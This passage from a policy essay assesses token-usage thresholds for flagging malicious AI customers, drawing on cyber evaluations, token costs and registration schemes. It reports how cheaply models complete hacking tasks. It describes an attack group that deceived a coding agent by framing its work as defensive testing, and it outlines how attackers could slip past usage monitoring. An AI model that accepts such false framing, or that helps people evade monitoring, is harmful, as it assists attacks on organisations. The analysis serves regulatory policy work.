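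If each of the 10,000 flagged customers had to pay for a safety assessment, at an invented price of $20,000, the total would be $200 million. That is $40 million for each malicious account on the list, and an assessment might not expose the account's owner. Short notifications would cost $390,000 in total at $39 each, the Department of Commerce's estimate for an identity check. Even at ten times that price, they would cost only about 2% as much as the assessments.

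However, a notification doesn't show whether someone is malicious, because a criminal can write "software testing" on the form just as a legitimate user would. The regulator gets a list of names, which is useful mainly when there is some other reason to suspect someone on it.

Training thresholds produce false alarms too, but far fewer, and those fall on developers instead of their customers.

### How much inference hacking takes

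The assumption that half of the malicious users are heavy users may be an overestimate. The best evidence comes from hacking tests, in which evaluators ask models to break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, strongly supports the view that inference matters. Recent models could make use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allowed. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, they succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

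AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the token count doubles. If that trend continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to succeed half the time.

AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, measures the gain in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could be expected to succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the task length rose to about 14 hours. Models also seemed to improve faster over the past year when given the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million tokens.

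Longer attacks need more tokens. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, the one on which GLM-5.2 stalled. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts, and models were still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens. The network had no active defenders, so a real company might be harder to attack.

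There is also some contrary evidence. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, yet doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped. The model used up its tokens without getting closer to a solution. AISI thinks this used to be common and that frontier models began to do better in late 2025, so the conflicting results may each be right for the models tested.

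New models also need less inference for the same attack, which is a bigger problem for supporters of an inference threshold. The longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow hacking tests take a person up to 12 hours. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at these tasks nearly every time with 2.5 million tokens, less than the 3 million used by the ordinary agent task of 300 calls.

### Harmless work needs inference too

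Extra inference helps with ordinary tasks as well as dangerous ones, which gives regulators less reason to treat heavy use as suspicious. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models across several fields, with much larger budgets than usual. All ten models tested on narrow hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. All six tested on ordinary command-line work were also still improving at that test's limit of 10 million. On hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied a lot between models.

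Health questions were the exception, with every model levelling off within the usual 16,000 tokens and a budget of 10 million adding only 0.3 points. AISI gives the common explanation that extra compute helps most where answers can be checked. The tasks that gain most from inference therefore include some of the most useful and some of the most dangerous.

The amounts don't separate them either. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a hacking attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, the 650 million tokens in the example above would cost only about $130. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave two publicly available Claude models a set of hacking challenges that most human participants had failed the year before, even with a chatbot's help. The models solved each one in under an hour, with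 little guidance, and the whole set cost less than $20.

| Use | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Meta's staff, 30 days | 60 trillion tokens |
| OpenAI's heaviest user, one month | 100 billion tokens |
| Machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 6 billion output tokens |
| Simulated attack on a company network, one attempt | Up to 100 million tokens |
| Narrow hacking task, one attempt | Up to 50 million tokens, about $10 |
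| All the challenges in the test of publicly available models | Under $20 |
| Rewrite of GitHub's Copilot software | $120,000 |
| Theoretical physics problem | 750,000 tokens, $2.33 |

Someone could make ten attempts at the simulated network attack with a billion tokens, which is 1% of what OpenAI's heaviest user uses in a month. A limit per user low enough to flag those ten attempts would also flag many programmers. A limit per task would have much the same problem, since the Fermat proof used at least 60 times as many tokens as one attempt at the attack.

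A larger criminal operation would be easier to notice. AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for weeks of work. Someone attacking thousands of organisations at once would also use many more tokens, although the cost itself becomes a barrier at that scale. But an attacker who needs only one success can use well under what an ordinary programmer does.

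The physics problems in the table come from Chandra and colleagues, who asked specialists for 50 unpublished research calculations. A typical one would take a world expert about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them for $116 in total. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 27 times as many tokens and solved 27 problems. Most of DeepSeek's tokens were cached, and each model did the set only once, so the comparison is rough. Still, a regulator looking at token counts would have flagged the weaker system.

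There is good evidence that more inference usually makes a given model better at a given hacking task, but it doesn't follow that the accounts using the most inference are the dangerous ones. I can find very little evidence that they are, and the prices above make the claim look doubtful.

### Three ways to spare legitimate users

Supporters of an inference threshold can accept most of this and still defend a crude filter. The law could require very little of the people it flags, let known institutions register once, or apply only in sensitive fields. The invented example gives a rough idea of what each option could achieve if we assume that 9,000 of the 10,000 flagged accounts belong to institutions that register, and that 500 of the flagged accounts do security work, including all five malicious ones.

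| Whom the regulator examines | Accounts | Malicious accounts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone above the line | 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% |
| Those not registered | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Those doing security work | 500 | 5 | 1% |

**Tolerating false alarms** is reasonable if the duty is a short notification, which puts little burden on each customer and fits Heim and Koessler's principle of light duties for crude measures. But lawmakers would have to keep raising the threshold. Altman said that OpenAI's top user had gone from about 100,000 tokens a month to 100 billion in a little over six years, nearly a tenfold increase each year. Ordinary users' consumption probably grew more slowly, but a fixed threshold could soon apply to far more than 1% of them. If the law instead always flagged the top 1%, the number of false alarms would stay manageable, but some customers would be flagged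 every year even if all of them were harmless.

Registration is easier because use is concentrated. A regulator could start with the nearly 200 organisations that had passed a trillion tokens with OpenAI. Even at $4,500 each, the highest figure in the survey of banks' customer reviews that cloud companies cited, checking 200 organisations would cost $900,000, and checking 9,000 would cost about $40 million. Apart from updates, each organisation would need to be checked only once.

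The drawback of registration is that the regulator stops looking at anyone inside a registered organisation. If Meta were registered, an employee who used a billion tokens to attack another company would account for only 1/60,000 of Meta's use in a month. A criminal could also steal a registered organisation's login. In the example, if one of the five malicious users did either of these things, the regulator would be looking at only the other four.

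Registration is also awkward for companies that resell access. When Anthropic reached $5 billion in revenue, about $1.2 billion came from Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to PYMNTS. Registering Cursor would show that it is a legitimate business, but its customers type the requests. Either they would all share Cursor's exemption, or Cursor would have to check them itself.

The people left outside the register would mostly be small firms, new companies and amateurs. Chandra and colleagues mention that some agents that solved open mathematical problems were working for people with no formal training in the subject. Such a person would have to explain a month of heavy computing to a regulator, while a university department doing the same work would not. A free and simple form would reduce the unfairness, but an attacker could also fill it in easily.

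**Rules for sensitive fields** look best in the table, but they rely on someone knowing what each account is doing, which requires the more intrusive kinds of monitoring. The boundaries of these fields are also unclear. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, was rewritten partly to eliminate memory errors. Attackers often exploit such errors, so a regulator could count the project as security work or as ordinary maintenance.

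The link between inference and danger is best established in hacking, but defenders are heavy users there too. Before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software (Axios, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026). *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws by May, of which Anthropic estimated that 6,202 were serious. A cyber-only rule without exemptions would slow this defensive work along with the attacks it is meant to prevent.

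A regulator could combine the two ideas by having known security firms register and looking more closely at everyone else in the field, which would avoid some of that. But attackers already pose as defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a group that built an attack system around a commercial coding agent and passed its work off to the model as defensive testing. A regulator would have to check such claims more carefully than the model did, and would still not see attackers who run open-weight models themselves.

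In biology, a rule based on heavy use might catch almost nobody. If dangerous questions are like the health questions in McFadyen and colleagues' tests, a model gives its best answer within a few thousand tokens. Health advice differs from help with a pathogen, and an agent that designs molecules with specialised software might gain much more from extra compute. But someone who needs only a short written answer would use far too little compute to trigger the rule.
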